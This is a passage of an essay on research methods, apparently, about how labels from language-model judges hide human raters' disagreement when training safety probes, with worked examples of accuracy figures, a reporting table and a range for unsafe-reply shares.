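Even a judge that predicted the majority perfectly would give the two dissenters little reason to accept the label "unsafe". They would learn that they were outvoted, which the original five labels already showed. No one in these studies was asked whether they accepted a judge's decision.

A language-model judge could give some raters a reason to change their minds by correcting a factual mistake, such as an overestimate of how many people end up in hospital after a fast. But that reason would be the evidence, which a person could present just as well.

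A model's explanation is less useful if the model was given the answer to defend. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the example explanations for their training data, and gave it the majority label and the vote shares as guidance. People then checked the explanations. Such explanations may describe a dispute well, but GPT-4o did not reach the label by reasoning from them, so a dissenter who refuted one would not have shown that the label was wrong.

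People may also accept a label because they accept the procedure behind it. The rater who thinks adults should be free to fast might tolerate the label "unsafe" if it came from a published policy that raters had helped write and could challenge. A language model could apply that policy, but people would have to settle the dispute themselves by agreeing on the policy.

### What a judge's label does to a probe

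Suppose a researcher has 1,000 replies, and five raters agree on 800 of them and split three to two on the other 200. A probe that always gives the majority's answer matches every rater's label on the 800 replies but only 60 percent of the labels on the rest. Its overall accuracy is (800 + 0.6 × 200) / 1,000, or 92 percent, and no probe that gives one answer per reply can do better. If a language-model judge labels the replies instead, a probe can reach 100 percent because each reply has only one label, even though the raters still disagree about 200 of them.

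Majority labels also hide this disagreement, but other researchers can often go back to the annotators' saved votes. If a language-model judge produced the only labels, there are no human votes to consult.

The judge's labels can also make the probe more confident. With vote shares as labels, training moves the probe's output for replies like the fasting one towards 0.6. If the judge labels all such replies unsafe, training moves the output towards 1 instead, and the probe ends up scoring fasting plans about as high as instructions for making a bomb.

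The researcher could ask the judge to estimate the vote share, then train the probe on that estimate. This would be better than training on a confident label, but the errors that Ni and colleagues measured would pass into the probe. Collecting people's votes on a sample of the disputed replies would show how large those errors are.

High accuracy is also harder to interpret if the judge and the model under study resemble each other. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that judges agree partly because developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. The model under study probably learned from much of the same text, so a probe may easily find the judge's standard in its activations. The result would be evidence that two language models classify harm similarly, though people might classify it differently.

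Moskvoretskii and colleagues got nearly the same "evil" direction with judges from two companies. That could happen if both judges apply a standard that people don't share, so it doesn't show that people's labels would have produced the same direction.

A researcher could test this by training one probe on a judge's labels and another on people's vote shares for the same replies, then checking which better predicts the answers of people whose votes were not used to train either probe. The researcher should compare the probes separately on clear and disputed replies, since they would probably agree on the clear ones.

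### Reporting that keeps the dispute visible

Researchers can use a judge and still report where people disagree. Suppose a judge has labelled 1,000 replies. The researchers choose 200 at random and have six people rate each one. They use three of the ratings to sort the replies into agreed and disputed, and the other three to test the judge, which avoids the selection problem that He and colleagues identified. They test the judge and a held-out person against the same two raters at a time. The results might look like this:

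| Replies, sorted by the first three raters | Share of replies | Judge's match with the other raters | Held-out person's match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 75% | 94% | 95% |
| They split | 25% | 61% | 63% |

In this invented case, the overall figure would be about 86 percent. Readers who saw only that number might think the judge gets one reply in seven wrong. The table shows that the judge does nearly as well as a person on both kinds of reply, and that people have no settled answer for a quarter of the replies.

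He and colleagues also offer a single score for comparing judges, on which 0 means random scoring and 1 means agreeing with people as closely as they agree with one another. The score gives less weight to disputed items. In the ratings of how well messages explained a change, the most disputed items made up half of the data but only 17 percent of the weight. That makes sense for ranking judges, but readers who want to know about the disputes still need the table.

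The researchers should also describe the six people and how they worked, because Narayanan's judge would have looked good or useless depending on the panel. If they use several judges, they should report side by side the agreement among judges, among people, and between judges and people, as Mukherjee and colleagues do. If the form allows only "safe" or "unsafe", they could let people tick both on 100 of the replies to find out how often raters see a case for both.

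Doubtful replies also affect claims about how often a chatbot is unsafe. Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range:

lowest share = clearly unsafe replies / all replies

highest share = (clearly unsafe replies + doubtful replies) / all replies

If 200 of the 1,000 replies are clearly unsafe and 100 are doubtful, between 20 and 30 percent are unsafe. Missing some of the doubtful replies would make this range too narrow. Disagreement among models can help find them, but people also need to check a random sample.

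Researchers can apply the same idea to a probe by training it twice, once with every doubtful reply labelled "safe" and once with all of them labelled "unsafe". They can then subtract each probe's direction from the model's activations and count how often the model still refuses. If both subtractions reduce refusals by about the same amount, that finding doesn't depend on who is right about the doubtful replies. If only one does, the researchers should report which labels produced the reduction.
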